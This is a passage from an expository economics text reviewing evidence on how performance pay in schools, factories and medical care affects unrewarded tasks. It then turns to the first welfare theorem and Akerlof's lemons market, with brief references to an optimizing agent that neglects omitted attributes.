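The opposing argument is that some goods, such as water to drink and air to breathe, are necessary for enjoying any others. Drupp quotes a definition of subsistence as something to which a person gives "absolute priority" over trade-offs with other goods. If such a requirement exists, no quantity of other goods makes up for falling below it, even if σ is high when people have plenty. Some would extend the requirement to things like sacred natural places, which people may refuse to see replaced even if technology might replace them. This extension is harder to defend,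 because respondents who say they would accept no substitute may still accept one when they have to choose.

The two views conflict less than they seem to, because the evidence for the first comes mostly from small losses and the argument for the second concerns very large ones. A government deciding whether to drain one wetland can reasonably rely on surveys, but they are much weaker evidence about an agent that will keep reducing an omitted attribute as long as doing so raises the measure it optimizes.

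Drupp reports a suggestion from a survey of experts that would accommodate both views. Governments would set physical limits that nobody may exceed, and weigh costs and benefits in the usual way only within those limits. In the factory, the manager would have to keep health at or above a minimum level while maximizing output. The owner could enforce this minimum without knowing σ, but would have to start measuring health and choose the minimum without knowing exactly where the threshold is.

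## Performance pay in schools and factories

In the model of shared effort, a bonus for one task improves unrewarded work if the tasks are complements, so that effort on one makes effort on the other easier, and harms it if they are substitutes, so that effort on one makes effort on the other harder. If science results improve when a school pays for math results, that does not prove that math and science teaching are complements. The spillover can have several other causes, some of which would not last or would not carry over to a different workplace.

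### What a spillover can reveal

Suppose a school starts paying teachers for their pupils' math scores, and science scores also rise even though they earn no bonus. One possible reason is that a teacher who comes to school for the math lesson can teach science with little extra effort. The subjects may also share skills, so that pupils who are better with numbers learn more science from the same lessons. Or teachers may think that someone is now watching them, or the bonus may have attracted better teachers.

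If science scores fall when teachers are paid for math scores, the teachers may have moved time from science to math. Gaming is different because it may reduce what pupils learn in math itself. A teacher who drills pupils in guessing at multiple-choice questions raises the math score without teaching much math.

| Possible cause | How a researcher could check for it |
|---|---|
| Cheaper effort | Record attendance and the amount of science teaching |
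| Shared skills | See whether science improves where science teaching stays the same |
| Belief in being watched | Give another group the same visits and letters without a bonus, and measure science secretly |
| Better staff | Assign the bonus by lot after hiring, and follow the same teachers |
| Diverted time | Record the hours spent on science |
| Gaming | Give a second math test, in another format, that earns no bonus |

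When a bonus for math scores is assigned by lot, researchers can tell that it changed science scores, but not why. Its effects can also offset each other. If better math skills raise science scores by 5 points and shorter science lessons lower them by 3, researchers see a rise of 2 and may wrongly conclude that teachers took no time from science.

### Bonuses for teachers in India

Muralidharan and Sundararaman (2011), in *Teacher Performance Pay*, studied 300 government primary schools in rural Andhra Pradesh, India. They randomly assigned 100 schools to a bonus based on each teacher's own pupils, 100 to a bonus based on the whole school, and 100 to no bonus. Teachers earned 500 rupees for each percentage point of improvement in average math and language scores above a threshold, which was 5 points in the first year. The average bonus was about 3 percent of annual salary.

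Pupils also took tests in science and social studies, which were not rewarded. The table gives the effects in standard deviations, with 95 percent confidence intervals calculated from the published standard errors. After two years, the average gain in the two rewarded subjects was 0.22 standard deviations, enough to move the median pupil up about 9 percentile points.

| Subject | Rewarded? | Effect after one year | Effect after two years |
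|---|---|---|---|
| Math | Yes | 0.18 | 0.27 (0.17 to 0.38) |
| Language | Yes | 0.12 | 0.17 (0.08 to 0.25) |
| Science | No | 0.11 | 0.11 (0.03 to 0.20) |
| Social studies | No | 0.14 | 0.18 (0.08 to 0.28) |

The design rules out several other explanations for the gains. Monitoring alone did not raise scores, because schools with the same tests, reports and unannounced visits but no bonus did no better than schools that had none of these. In the first year, schools heard about the science and social studies tests only a week in advance, which left little time to prepare. Teacher turnover was about the same with and without a bonus, so better staff cannot explain the gains. There was also little sign of gaming. Pupils in the bonus schools did better on both new and repeated questions, and on questions that put a familiar skill in an unfamiliar form.

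Two explanations remain. Teachers may have found it easier to put effort into the unrewarded subjects, or pupils may have used skills from math and language in them. Muralidharan and Sundararaman favor the second explanation, because the advantage in the unrewarded subjects disappears when they compare pupils with similar progress in math and language. The remaining difference is 0.01 in social studies and −0.05 in science, and neither is clearly different from zero. They conclude that the bonus schools did nothing different in these subjects, and that progress in math and especially language carried over.

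One teacher typically teaches every subject to a grade, which weakens the comparison. A teacher who worked harder in every lesson would raise all four scores. Comparing pupils with equal progress in math and language would then also remove the effect of the extra science teaching, making that effect look like a carryover from language.

The source of the extra effort also matters. About a quarter of teachers were absent on a typical visit, with or without a bonus, and observers saw no difference in what teachers did in class. But 16 percent of teachers in the bonus schools said they had held extra classes outside school hours, compared with 5 percent in the other schools, and 30 percent said they had given practice tests, compared with 14 percent. Extra classes outside school hours need not take time from science lessons. In this respect, the Indian teachers resembled the worker with no limit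 on hours, whose maintenance improved along with production, rather than the one with a six-hour shift.

### Prizes for teachers in Kenya

*Teacher Incentives* (Glewwe, Ilias and Kremer, 2010) reports a trial in 100 Kenyan primary schools that the education ministry considered particularly in need of help. In 1998 and 1999, a charity offered prizes in 50 of them, chosen at random. Schools competed on the average district exam results of grades 4 to 8, and 24 of the 50 won. Every teacher of those grades in a winning school got a prize, such as a suit or a tea set, worth between 21 and 43 percent of a typical month's salary. Pupils who missed the exam counted as having very low scores, so that schools would try to keep them from dropping out.

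Scores on the prize formula rose substantially, but about two-thirds of the rise came from more pupils sitting the exam. The dropout rate did not change. Pupils who sat the district exams scored higher, but gains on separate exams not linked to the prizes were small and statistically insignificant. Gains were larger on multiple-choice questions than on fill-in-the-blank questions. Teachers did not come to school more often or set more homework, but they held more exam preparation sessions.

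These results suggest that teachers coached pupils more than they diverted time from broader teaching. Diverting time should have lowered scores on the unlinked exams, and Glewwe and colleagues find no sign of a drop. The coaching had some value to the pupils, because exam results decide who gets a place in secondary school. But a pupil who gains a place takes it from another, so Glewwe and colleagues regard effort that raises only the scores as socially wasteful.

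In the year after the prizes ended, the gains on the formula disappeared. The estimated effects on test scores remained positive but were smaller and statistically insignificant. In an earlier working paper, Glewwe and colleagues took the fading as consistent with teachers manipulating short-run scores. Muralidharan and Sundararaman reply that the effects of almost all education programs fade when the programs stop. Fading alone is therefore weak evidence of coaching, and the exams not linked to the prizes are much better evidence.

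The Kenyan trial also gives a reason to be careful with the Indian evidence on extra classes, which comes from interviews with teachers. In Kenya, 75 percent of teachers said they had set more homework because of the prizes, but their pupils reported no difference in homework from other schools. However, the Indian teachers who reported extra classes did have pupils who made more progress.

### High-stakes tests in Chicago

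In 1996 Chicago attached serious consequences, rather than bonuses, to test results. Low-scoring pupils, for instance, could have to repeat a year. Jacob (2005), in *Accountability, Incentives and Behavior*, finds that scores rose on the high-stakes exam, with no comparable gains on a low-stakes state exam. He attributes most of the rise to test-specific skills and greater pupil effort. Teachers also shifted away from science and social studies, placed more pupils in special education, and held some back before the rules required it.

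The policy was not randomly assigned. According to Education Next's *High Stakes in Chicago*, Jacob looked for a break in the trend of scores for pupils in grades 3, 6 and 8 from 1993 to 2000, and compared Chicago with other large Midwestern cities. This makes it less likely that a general improvement in schools explains the rise. The lack of gains on the state exam is harder to interpret. If pupils tried harder on the exam that could make them repeat a year, part of the gap between the two exams reflects their effort on the day and is weak evidence of what their teachers had taught them.

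A measure can also leave out people. If a school is paid only for how many pupils pass, it earns nothing for progress by a pupil who is far from the pass mark. Suppose the pass mark is 50, three pupils are on course to score 20, 48 and 80, and an hour of extra help adds 5 points to any one pupil's score. Only an hour with the second pupil changes the pass rate. If the bonus depended on the average score instead, an hour with any of the three would be worth the same to the school.

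In *Left Behind by Design* (2010), Neal and Schanzenbach studied Chicago's 1996 reform and No Child Left Behind, a federal law that the city implemented in 2002. Both led to noteworthy gains in reading and math for pupils in the middle of the achievement range, but not for the least academically advantaged. Their 2007 working paper found only mixed evidence of gains for the most advantaged. In slides about the research, they quote a press account of instructions to teachers: "We were told to cross off the kids who would never pass."

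Muralidharan and Sundararaman based the Indian bonus on the average gain of all pupils to avoid the problem. Pupils at every starting level gained at least 0.1 standard deviations on average. India and Chicago differ in many other ways, so this is only suggestive evidence that the bonus formula made the difference. Better evidence comes from within Chicago, where the pass mark was harder to reach in some grades and years than in others. Neal and Schanzenbach conclude that the choice of standard determines how much time teachers give to pupils of different abilities.

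These effects can last well beyond school. Education Next (2015) reports that test-based accountability in Texas improved the graduation rates and later earnings of disadvantaged pupils in schools at risk of a failing rating, but that similar pupils in schools trying to win recognition for high performance ended up with less education and lower incomes. Nobody rewarded schools for their pupils' adult earnings, so both effects on earnings were spillovers.

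### Output and defects in Chinese factories

Teachers usually know that someone can find out how their pupils do in other subjects, but in *Testing the Theory of Multitasking*, Hong, Hossain and colleagues (2018) tested what happens when workers believe that nobody can trace poor quality to them. The experiment, described in detail in the paper's 2015 version, involved 126 workers in five factories in Fujian province, who did simple jobs such as packing clocks and plugging circuits into alarms. Managers counted each worker's output but checked at most 5 percent of the products, and did not record who had made them. The researchers hired inspectors who secretly examined everything.

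After a baseline period, each worker had about a day with a bonus and about a day without one, in random order. On the bonus day, workers earned extra for each unit above an hourly target that averaged 24 percent above normal output. On the other day, they got a letter thanking them for their hard work. The bonus came to about 40 percent of base pay.

Some of the factories normally paid by the hour and others by the piece, and their results were very different. The table shows the change in output from the baseline and average defects as a share of all the mistakes workers could have made.

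| Normal pay | Output with letter | Output with bonus | Defects at baseline | Defects with letter | Defects with bonus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| By the hour (64 workers) | +23% | +65% | 1.9% | 2.4% | 3.2% |
| By the piece (62 workers) | +1% | +5% | 0.13% | 0.12% | 0.13% |

(Hong and colleagues give the largest rise in output as 50 percent, but this is a difference in logarithms, which corresponds to 65 percent. The 95 percent interval is from 56 to 74 percent for hourly workers, and from 2 to 8 percent for the others.)

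Among hourly workers, the bonus clearly reduced quality, but the size of the effect is less certain. In a regression that compares workers with themselves, defects rise to about 2.6 times the baseline, with an interval from 1.3 to 5.3. The regression uses the logarithm of the defect rate, which is undefined for the roughly one-quarter of hours in which workers made no mistakes, so Hong and colleagues added a tiny number to every rate. As a result, an hour with one mistake in a thousand counts as having 10,000 times the defects of a perfect hour. They report that the conclusions hold with other adjustments and without logarithms, but the simple averages in the table are a more trustworthy guide to the size of the effect.

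The hourly workers plainly had slack, since a letter alone raised their output by almost a quarter. The same regression shows no increase in defects with the letter, though the unadjusted average rose somewhat. So these workers could probably have produced much more without making more mistakes. With a bonus for quantity alone, they used up the slack and also cut quality. The managers may still have benefited, because output rose even after subtracting the defects. Whether customers benefited depends on how much a defect matters, and a faulty alarm can harm its owner far more than a badly packed clock.

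Hong and colleagues find no statistically significant loss of quality among workers on piece rates, but their estimate is too imprecise to rule out a large one. The confidence interval runs from a fall in defects of about 43 percent to more than a tripling. The bonus also hardly changed how much these workers produced, so it had little chance to affect quality. The factories, rather than the researchers, had chosen the normal form of pay to suit their main products, and the piece-rate workers did different jobs from the other workers, with far fewer mistakes from the start.

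### When a bonus suggests that someone is checking

Other studies find that quality holds up or even improves under piece rates. In *Carrots That Look Like Sticks*, Al-Ubaydli, Andersen and colleagues (2015) try to reconcile this mixed evidence with the standard theory. In the working paper, they use laboratory and field experiments to show that piece rates can lead to both more output and higher quality than a fixed wage. Their explanation is that workers don't know how well an employer can monitor them. They see an offer of piece rates as a sign that the employer is good at monitoring, so they take more care.

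Suppose a worker dislikes the extra trouble of careful work as much as losing 3 in pay, and dislikes getting caught doing careless work as much as losing 20. On a fixed wage, she thinks there is a 10 percent chance of a check. Her expected loss from carelessness is 2, which is less than 3, so she is careless. Under a piece rate, careful work also slows her down and loses her 2 in pay, which brings her loss from being careful to 5. But if she infers from the piece rate that the chance of a check is 30 percent, her expected loss from carelessness rises to 6, and she is careful.

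If she later learns that the chance is still 10 percent, she has more reason to be careless than before, because care now costs 5 instead of 3. This kind of positive spillover depends on what the worker believes about the employer. It is weak evidence of whether quantity and quality are complements, and it may disappear once she has done the job for a long time.

Al-Ubaydli, Andersen and Gneezy, in *For love or money*, describe a field experiment in which researchers secretly and accurately measured every dimension of workers' effort. The secrecy let them see what workers did when they had no reason to expect a check. Workers who received a gift put more effort into what the employer could observe and less into what it could not, which suggests that even goodwill can go mainly into visible work.

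The studies that Hong and colleagues review also suggest that the effect of incentives on quality depends on how visible quality is. Hossain and List had earlier tested bonuses in one of the same factories, on tasks where managers could observe quality, and found no loss of quality. Chetty, Saez and Sandor paid academic referees to submit their reports on time. The referees' recommendations to the editor, who knew their names, were as good as before, but their anonymous reports to authors became slightly shorter. In Lazear's study of workers who installed car windshields at piece rates, the workers had to replace defective windshields at their own cost, so quality affected their earnings even though the piece rate didn't measure it.

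### Do slack and shared skills protect unrewarded work?

Positive spillovers don't necessarily occur wherever people had been doing less than they could, or wherever the rewarded and unrewarded tasks draw on the same skills. Muralidharan and Sundararaman expected bonuses to do well in India partly because many teachers were absent or not teaching, and so could have done more. They also thought that preparing for exams there was not very different from good teaching.

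| Case | Slack at the start | Unrewarded outcome | What happened to it |
|---|---|---|---|
| India | A quarter of teachers absent | Science and social studies scores | Improved |
| Kenya | A fifth of teachers absent | Scores on unlinked exams | No clear change |
| Chicago | Unclear | Low-stakes exam scores | No gain comparable to the high-stakes exam |
| Chicago | Unclear | Teaching of science and social studies | Declined |
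| China, hourly pay | Large | Quality that managers could not trace | Got worse |
| China, piece rates | Probably small | Quality that managers could not trace | No clear change |

Slack is a poor predictor on its own. Kenya had almost as much of it as India, and the hourly workers in China had a lot. As on the badly run platform, slack leaves room to improve the unrewarded part but gives nobody a reason to do so. The Indian data offer little support for a simple effect of slack even on the rewarded scores. The bonus was no more effective for teachers who were often absent, though this estimate is very imprecise. It seemed to work somewhat better for teachers whom observers saw actively teaching.

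Shared skills explain the Indian results better, but they don't easily explain what happened in Chicago. Reading presumably helps American pupils with science too, yet teachers there moved away from the same two subjects that improved in India. Jacob's finding is about what teachers did, however, while the Indian finding is about pupils' scores, so better reading may have made up for some of the lost science teaching in Chicago. Most of the Indian pupils were also far behind, and a gain in basic literacy may have helped them with other subjects in a way that it would not help pupils who could already read their textbooks.

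The pattern is weak because the cases are few and differ in country, incentive and type of work, so almost any two or three conditions could be made to fit them. Together, they support at most the claim that a positive spillover is more likely when the extra effort comes from unused time, the rewarded work builds skills that the unrewarded work needs, and there is no easier way to raise the measure. India came closest to meeting all three conditions. In Kenya, teachers could raise the measure more easily by coaching students for multiple-choice questions, and workers in the Chinese factories could do so by taking less care.

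A stronger test would vary these conditions within one workplace. Researchers could randomly assign some workers a bonus for quantity, tell half of each group that inspectors will check their quality, and let half work extra hours. If quality fell only among workers with the bonus and a fixed shift, the likely cause would be that they shifted time from quality to quantity. If quality fell whenever workers with the bonus expected no inspection, even when they could work extra hours, then extra time would not be enough to protect quality.

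## Performance pay in medical care

Doctors keep better records of their unrewarded work than teachers or factory workers do. A practice paid to test some patients' cholesterol also keeps notes on patients whose tests earn nothing, so researchers can follow unrewarded care for years before and after the payments begin. Governments have also withdrawn some of these payments, so researchers can see how much of the rewarded work continues without them.

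### Paid and unpaid care in England

In April 2004 the UK tied as much as a quarter of family doctors' income to a long list of targets, the Quality and Outcomes Framework. One target was the share of diabetic patients with a recent cholesterol test on file. In *Effect of financial incentives on incentivised and non-incentivised clinical activities*, Doran, Kontopantelis and colleagues (2011) followed 653,500 patients at 148 English practices. They chose 42 indicators of good care, 23 that the scheme paid for and 19 that it did not. Care was already improving quickly, so they projected each indicator forward from its 2000 to 2003 trend and compared the projection with what happened.

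In the first year, 22 of the 23 paid indicators exceeded their projections, by between 1 and 38 percentage points, while the unpaid ones stayed on trend overall. By the third year, only 14 of the paid indicators were still above projection. Unpaid indicators for tests and checks were 5.6 points below trend. Unpaid prescribing indicators were also below trend, but the results varied a lot between them.

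| Recorded check | Paid? | 2002–3 | 2004–5 | 2006–7 | Points above or below trend, 2006–7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smoking status after a stroke | Yes | 35% | 86% | 83% | +15.2 |
| Cholesterol in diabetes | Yes | 76% | 92% | 93% | −2.5 |
| Cholesterol in peripheral arterial disease | No | 31% | 48% | 54% | −9.5 |
| Blood pressure at ages 25 to 44 | No | 64% | 70% | 72% | +0.2 |

An indicator can fall below its trend without getting worse. Cholesterol testing in peripheral arterial disease (narrowed arteries, usually in the legs) rose every year, but more slowly than projected. The payments began everywhere at once, so there were no unpaid practices to show whether the old trends would have continued. Some paid tests, such as cholesterol testing in diabetes, also fell below trend because an indicator above 90 percent has little room to rise. This limit can't explain the shortfall for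 an unpaid test at 54 percent. The slowdown in unpaid care is therefore probably real, but the estimate of its size depends on a projection four years past the last year of the trend.

*Effect of UK Quality and Outcomes Framework pay-for-performance programme* (Ho, Mercer and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 30 studies of the scheme. After three years, the median paid indicator was only 0.7 points above trend, and the median unpaid indicator was 1.9 points below. All of the review's figures for unpaid indicators come from Doran and colleagues, so it is not independent evidence that the scheme harmed unpaid care.

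### The same patient or a different complaint

The effort-cost account predicts that payments will affect some kinds of unpaid care differently from others. Suppose a patient has heart disease and arthritis, and a nurse has 5 minutes left for checks. A blood test takes 4 minutes, nearly all of it spent drawing blood, and testing the same sample for something else adds 1 minute. Weighing the patient, which is useful for the arthritis, takes 2 minutes.

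Before the scheme, the nurse weighs the patient and then has too little time for a blood test. Once cholesterol tests earn money, the nurse draws blood, uses the last minute to add an unpaid blood sugar test, and skips the weighing. The two blood tests are complements because doing one reduces the effort needed for the other, while the cholesterol test and the weighing compete for the same few minutes. Unpaid care should therefore improve for conditions in the scheme and get worse for other conditions.

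The early evidence partly fits. Doran and colleagues cite studies of smaller groups of patients in which care that earned no payment improved somewhat in the first year for conditions covered by the incentives, but not for other conditions. In *Information, Loss Framing, and Spillovers in Pay-for-Performance*, Bauhoff and Kandpal (2024) report a randomized experiment in which 1,359 Nigerian health workers received a checklist of important actions and treated hypothetical patients, with a reward, a penalty or no incentive. Both kinds of incentive improved performance by 20 percent and improved unpaid actions in the same consultation. But the hypothetical patients had no other complaints and no other patients were waiting, so the experiment provides little evidence about competition for time.

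The later English results fit less well. Four of the unpaid indicators were blood tests for patients with heart disease or high blood pressure, both paid conditions. By the third year, at least three of the four were significantly below trend. Blood pressure checks on younger adults in general, which busy practices could easily have neglected, stayed on trend.

One possible reason is that staff ran out of time, as happened with maintenance in the six-hour shift. If a screen prompts a nurse to record a patient's smoking status, which earns money, the nurse has less time for unpaid work such as a blood sugar test. Doran and colleagues suggest that such prompts may have worsened the effects on unpaid care. But most paid indicators had leveled off after the first year, so it isn't clear why they would have taken more time later.

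Alternatively, practices may have diverted improvement work, such as setting up reminder systems, away from unpaid care, rather than consultation time. Suppose the rate for an unpaid test had been rising by 4 points a year, but after the scheme's first year practices turned their attention elsewhere and the rise slowed to 1 point a year. The rate would be on trend after one year but 6 points below it after three. This explanation fits the timing, although nobody recorded how practices divided their improvement work.

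### When the payments stopped

In 2014 the framework dropped many of its payments. Minchin, Roland and colleagues (2018), in *Quality of Care in the United Kingdom after Removal of Financial Incentives*, tracked 12 indicators that lost their payments and 6 that kept them, in 2,819 English practices with more than 20 million patients. Recorded performance fell immediately on all 12. The largest falls were in health advice, where one indicator fell by about 62 percentage points. The other 6 indicators changed little, according to the medical magazine Pulse.

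This is weak evidence against competition between the paid tasks. If they had competed for a fixed amount of effort, dropping 12 of them should have freed time for the other 6. But a practice already earning the maximum payment on those 6 had no financial reason to do more.

Ho and colleagues compare the introduction and withdrawal of payments for different kinds of care. The table gives the median difference from trend in percentage points.

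| Kind of indicator | Payment introduced, after 1 year | After 3 years | Payment withdrawn, after 1 year | After 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple checks, such as blood pressure | +5.8 | +0.6 | −16.0 | −18.0 |
| Complex checks, such as screening for diabetic eye disease | +24.3 | +10.1 | −36.6 | −46.1 |
| Results, such as controlled blood pressure | +2.6 | −0.7 | −8.0 | −12.7 |
| Treatments and vaccinations | +3.8 | +3.2 | −3.2 | −2.8 |

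Most of the indicators that gained payments were not the ones that later lost them, so the two halves of the table are not directly comparable. For similar indicators with data on both changes, performance fell after payments were withdrawn by at least as much as it had risen after they were introduced. Scotland ended the whole scheme in 2016 while England kept it, and *Estimated impact from the withdrawal of primary care financial incentives* (Morales, Minchin and colleagues, 2023) used England as a control group.

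Restarting payments can also have an effect. *Assessing the uptake of incentivised physical health checks* (2024), a study of people with serious mental illness, finds that uptake of weight, cholesterol and alcohol checks changed immediately when payments for them ended and again when the payments resumed.

The result was milder in east London, where practices could replace the framework with a local incentive scheme meant to encourage more holistic care. Tzortziou Brown, Hayre and Ford (2024), in *Opting out of the Quality and Outcomes Framework (QOF)*, find a small but statistically significant reduction after 29 of 36 practices left. The reduction may have been small because these practices chose to leave and still had other incentives.

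### Better care or better records

The number of recorded checks can rise because doctors do more checks or because they record more of the checks they do. If the payments mainly improved record-keeping, the changes should be largest for things that doctors enter themselves, such as advice, and small for treatment.

Much of the evidence follows this pattern. Five of the six largest gains that Doran and colleagues found were in recording whether patients smoked. Treatments changed much less than complex checks, both when payments began and when they ended. In *Financial incentives improve recognition but not treatment of cardiovascular risk factors*, Wilson, Rhodes and Payne (2017) studied 67,239 people with severe mental illness and found that doctors identified more of these patients' risk factors but did not treat them more. Ho and colleagues also report that blood pressure readings that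 counted toward payment were systematically lower than readings at other times of year, a sign of gaming.

But record-keeping doesn't explain all of the falls after 2014. Laboratory testing also fell, and in the University of Dundee's *Removal of GP incentives associated with decline in quality of care*, one of Minchin's coauthors takes this as a sign that patients' actual care changed.

Record-keeping plausibly explains much of the positive spillover. In a 2010 study that Ho and colleagues review, Sutton and colleagues found that doctors also recorded risk factors more often for patients whom the payments did not cover. A doctor who gets used to asking about smoking and noting the answer can do the same for everyone with little extra effort. The rewarded and unrewarded work are complementary in this case because doing one makes the other easier, but the task they share may be keeping notes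 rather than treating patients. Other studies in the review found similar "halo effects" on advice to quit and on how many cigarettes people smoked, so some of the benefit may have extended beyond record-keeping.

Better record-keeping does not explain the negative spillover well, because it should have raised the unpaid indicators. Staff may have recorded unpaid care less carefully while improving the paid entries. But the four unpaid blood tests for heart disease and high blood pressure depend on laboratories, so their shortfall more likely means that patients had fewer tests than they would have had if the earlier trend had continued.

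### Screening in California

*Can you get what you pay for?* (Mullen, Frank and Rosenthal, 2010) compared medical groups in California with a control group in Oregon and Washington, where the insurer PacifiCare kept the same records but paid no bonuses. PacifiCare announced small bonuses for the Californian groups in 2002, and six insurers, including PacifiCare, followed with a much larger scheme in 2003. These six insurers provided about 60 percent of the Californian groups' revenue.

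In their model, each measure depends on several kinds of quality. Most of the paid measures depended on finding the right patients and getting them to come in, while others depended more on doctors' time. Suppose a bonus raises the quality of scheduling by 10 and lowers the quality of doctors' attention by 4. A measure that gives scheduling a weight of 0.8 and attention a weight of 0.2 rises by 7.2. A measure with the weights reversed falls by 1.2, and it can fall even if it earns a bonus.

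Compared with the northwestern groups, cervical cancer screening rose by 3.5 points in the first year of the large scheme and 6 points in the second. Breast cancer screening, which the scheme also rewarded, didn't clearly change. Appropriate antibiotic use, which the scheme didn't reward and which depended on doctors, was about 4 points lower by the second year, but this estimate is marginally significant and relies on five control groups.

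Screening for chlamydia, a sexually transmitted infection, was unpaid until 2004 but seemed likely to benefit from the same reminder systems as the paid screening. Groups that did more cervical screening also tended to do more chlamydia screening, with a correlation of between 0.5 and 0.7. Yet chlamydia screening fell behind that in the northwestern groups by 2.5 points under the small scheme and 5.3 points in the first year of the large one. Once groups were paid for it, the gap shrank to 1.6 points, which was not clearly different from zero.

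Mullen and colleagues suggest that adding chlamydia screening to a reminder system still costs a little and earned the groups nothing. So the correlation poorly predicted what would happen once insurers rewarded only one of the two. Overall, they find neither a major improvement in care nor a notable disruption.

### Paying for quality in Rwanda

Rwanda's scheme paid health facilities for 24 services, from $0.09 for a first prenatal visit to $8.93 for an HIV test on an exposed child. It then multiplied the total by a score between 0 and 1 for the facility's overall quality. District officials set the score through unannounced visits every quarter.

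Suppose a facility's services earn $1,000 before being multiplied by the quality multiplier M. Raising M from 0.6 to 0.7 then adds $100 to the bonus. If the facility doubles its services, the same improvement adds $200. Higher quality also makes each extra service add more to the bonus. The formula therefore makes quality and the paid services complements in producing the bonus, which is the measure here, regardless of how they affect each other in the clinic.

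Sherry, Bauhoff and Mohanan (2016), in *Multitasking and Heterogeneous Treatment Effects in Pay-for-Performance in Health Care*, compared 12 districts that started the scheme in 2006 with 7 that started in 2008. Until then, facilities in the later districts got equivalent extra money, so the comparison isolates the effect of the incentive. The government assigned districts at random, but later redrew their boundaries and moved some areas into the treatment group. The data come from household surveys, so facilities could not exaggerate their own results.

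Births in health facilities, which earned one of the larger payments, rose by almost 10 percentage points from 30 percent. Among prenatal services with no payment of their own, urine tests rose by 5 points from 9 percent and iron supplements by 9 points from 30 percent. Other such services did not clearly change, and Sherry and colleagues found no clear sign that facilities neglected unpaid care. The gains in unpaid services could come from the multiplier or from services being provided in the same visit, and the study cannot separate the two. These services were also at least partly measured, because the officials' visits covered nearly all of a facility's work.

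Sherry and colleagues found no significant effect on health outcomes such as anemia. *Using Performance Incentives to Improve Medical Care Productivity and Health Outcomes*, a study of the same rollout, reports significant improvements in child health. The results may be compatible, because Sherry and colleagues describe those improvements as gains in children's weight and height for their age, which are different outcomes from anemia.

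### Published scores for nursing homes

Publicity can create incentives similar to those of pay. Lu (2012), in *Multitasking, Information Disclosure, and Product Quality*, studied a policy that made American nursing homes' scores public on some aspects of care but not others. The published scores improved and the unpublished ones got worse. Lu found no evidence that the homes cut their spending on quality or other inputs to it, which suggests that they shifted effort between tasks. Nonprofit homes responded in the same way, according to Lu's *How Do Nonprofits Respond to Quality Disclosure?*

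*Does information matter* reaches a different conclusion about the same policy. It compares states that published the scores early with later ones and finds that publication was generally unrelated to quality, although homes with more competitors improved more. The scores may also be inaccurate. *Under pressure* (2019), a study of nursing-home ratings, reports no direct evidence that homes filed false data but describes it as a strong possibility. If homes inflated the published scores, the gap between published and unpublished measures of care would partly reflect how they filled in the forms.

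### What nobody recorded

In all these studies, someone measured the unpaid care, so it is an imperfect stand-in for care that nobody measures. Doran and colleagues could use an indicator only if practices' electronic records contained the data. They found no unpaid indicator of a result such as controlled blood pressure, so they could compare only tests and prescriptions.

There is limited evidence of effects beyond those in the records. Ho and colleagues report that patients surveyed after the scheme began found it slightly harder to keep seeing the same doctor, and that many staff thought they were paying less attention to patients' own concerns. For conditions in the scheme, hospital admissions that good primary care can prevent had fallen by about 8 percent relative to other admissions by the third year, but other policies may have contributed. Deaths from these conditions did not fall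 faster than expected compared with similar countries.

None of this shows whether doctors listened less carefully or missed more unusual illnesses. A doctor who spends the last minute of an appointment on a question they are paid to ask may never hear about a symptom the patient was about to mention, and the record will still look complete.

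## Profit and consumer welfare in competitive markets

Schools, factories and health systems decide what to pay their staff for, whereas a firm in a competitive market gets its money from customers who can buy elsewhere and depends on workers who can leave. The *first welfare theorem* of economics is the strongest argument that optimizing a single measure can serve people well. Under its premises, firms like this that pursue only profit reach an outcome that is *Pareto efficient*, meaning that nobody can gain without someone else losing.

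### How prices bring health into profit

In the additive factory, a manager who maximized output spent 25 on workers' health, although people would have chosen 56. Suppose instead that the manager maximizes profit, that the people who value health for its own sake are the workers, and that they can compare factories before taking a job. They will accept 5√h less in pay to work in a factory that spends h on health. Raising h from 25 to 56 lowers output by about 6 but saves 12.5 in wages, so the manager chooses 56.

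The manager still cares only about profit, but health now has a price, which is the pay workers give up for it. Profit therefore reflects health at the value workers place on it. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's agent sacrifices whatever its measure omits, but if everything has a price, profit omits nothing that anyone would pay for.

The lecture slides *GE Analysis* (2025) state the theorem for an economy in which every relevant good has a market and a publicly known price. The full set of premises is:

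- *Price-taking.* No buyer or seller is large enough to affect prices.
- *Complete markets.* People can trade everything that matters to them.
- *Full information.* Buyers and sellers know the quality of what they trade.
- *No externalities.* Nobody's actions help or harm others except through prices.
- *Local non-satiation.* Whatever people have, some slightly different collection of goods would suit them better.

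Border, in *The welfare theorems and the core of an economy*, mentions only one condition, local non-satiation, because the definition of a competitive equilibrium already includes the others. In that equilibrium, each firm maximizes its profit at the going prices, people buy the goods they like best among those they can afford, and supply equals demand.

The proof is by contradiction. If the theorem were false, some other feasible arrangement would make Ann better off and nobody worse off. We then value everything in that arrangement at the equilibrium prices.

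1. Ann's new goods must cost more than her income, or she would have bought them already.
2. Everyone else's new goods must cost at least as much as their incomes. If Ben's cost less, he would have money left over, and by local non-satiation he could have afforded something he liked even better. He would then not have chosen what he did.
3. Added together, the new goods therefore cost more than everyone's income.
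4. Everyone's income is the value of what people own plus the profits of the firms. People start with the same possessions in both arrangements, so the firms' production plans must be worth more in the new one.
5. At least one firm could then have earned more at the equilibrium prices by switching to its new plan. But every firm was already earning as much as it could.

The proof requires every attribute to have a price, but it doesn't require any two attributes to be complements in production. The theorem is therefore very general, but an attribute can lose its protection when its price disappears or becomes inaccurate. *Incomplete Markets* (1991), a handbook chapter, calls the underlying theory an idealized framework "in which markets function at their best".

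### Quality that buyers cannot see

If workers can't tell how healthy a factory is until they take the job, wages can't depend on h, and the manager goes back to spending 25. Health doesn't fall to zero, because healthier workers still produce more. A manufacturer may have no such incentive to protect an attribute that only customers care about, such as whether a heater will catch fire in five years.

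Akerlof (1970), in *The Market for "Lemons"*, studied markets where buyers can judge only the average quality on sale. In these markets, a seller who improves quality shares most of the reward with competitors. If 100 sellers each sell one item, and one of them spends $1 to make its item worth $10 more, the average value rises by $0.10. The price rises by about the same amount, so the seller loses about $0.90.

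The market can also disappear. In Akerlof's example, the quality of used cars is spread evenly between 0 and 2. A car of quality x is worth x to its owner and 1.5x to a buyer, so every car should be sold. But at a price of 1, only the owners of cars worth less than 1 to them will sell. The average quality of those cars is 0.5, which is worth 0.75 to buyers, so nobody buys. Lowering the price doesn't help, because the better cars leave the market and the rest are still worth, on average, three-quarters of the price to buyers. If buyers have enough money for all the cars, the lost gains from trade average 0.5 per car.

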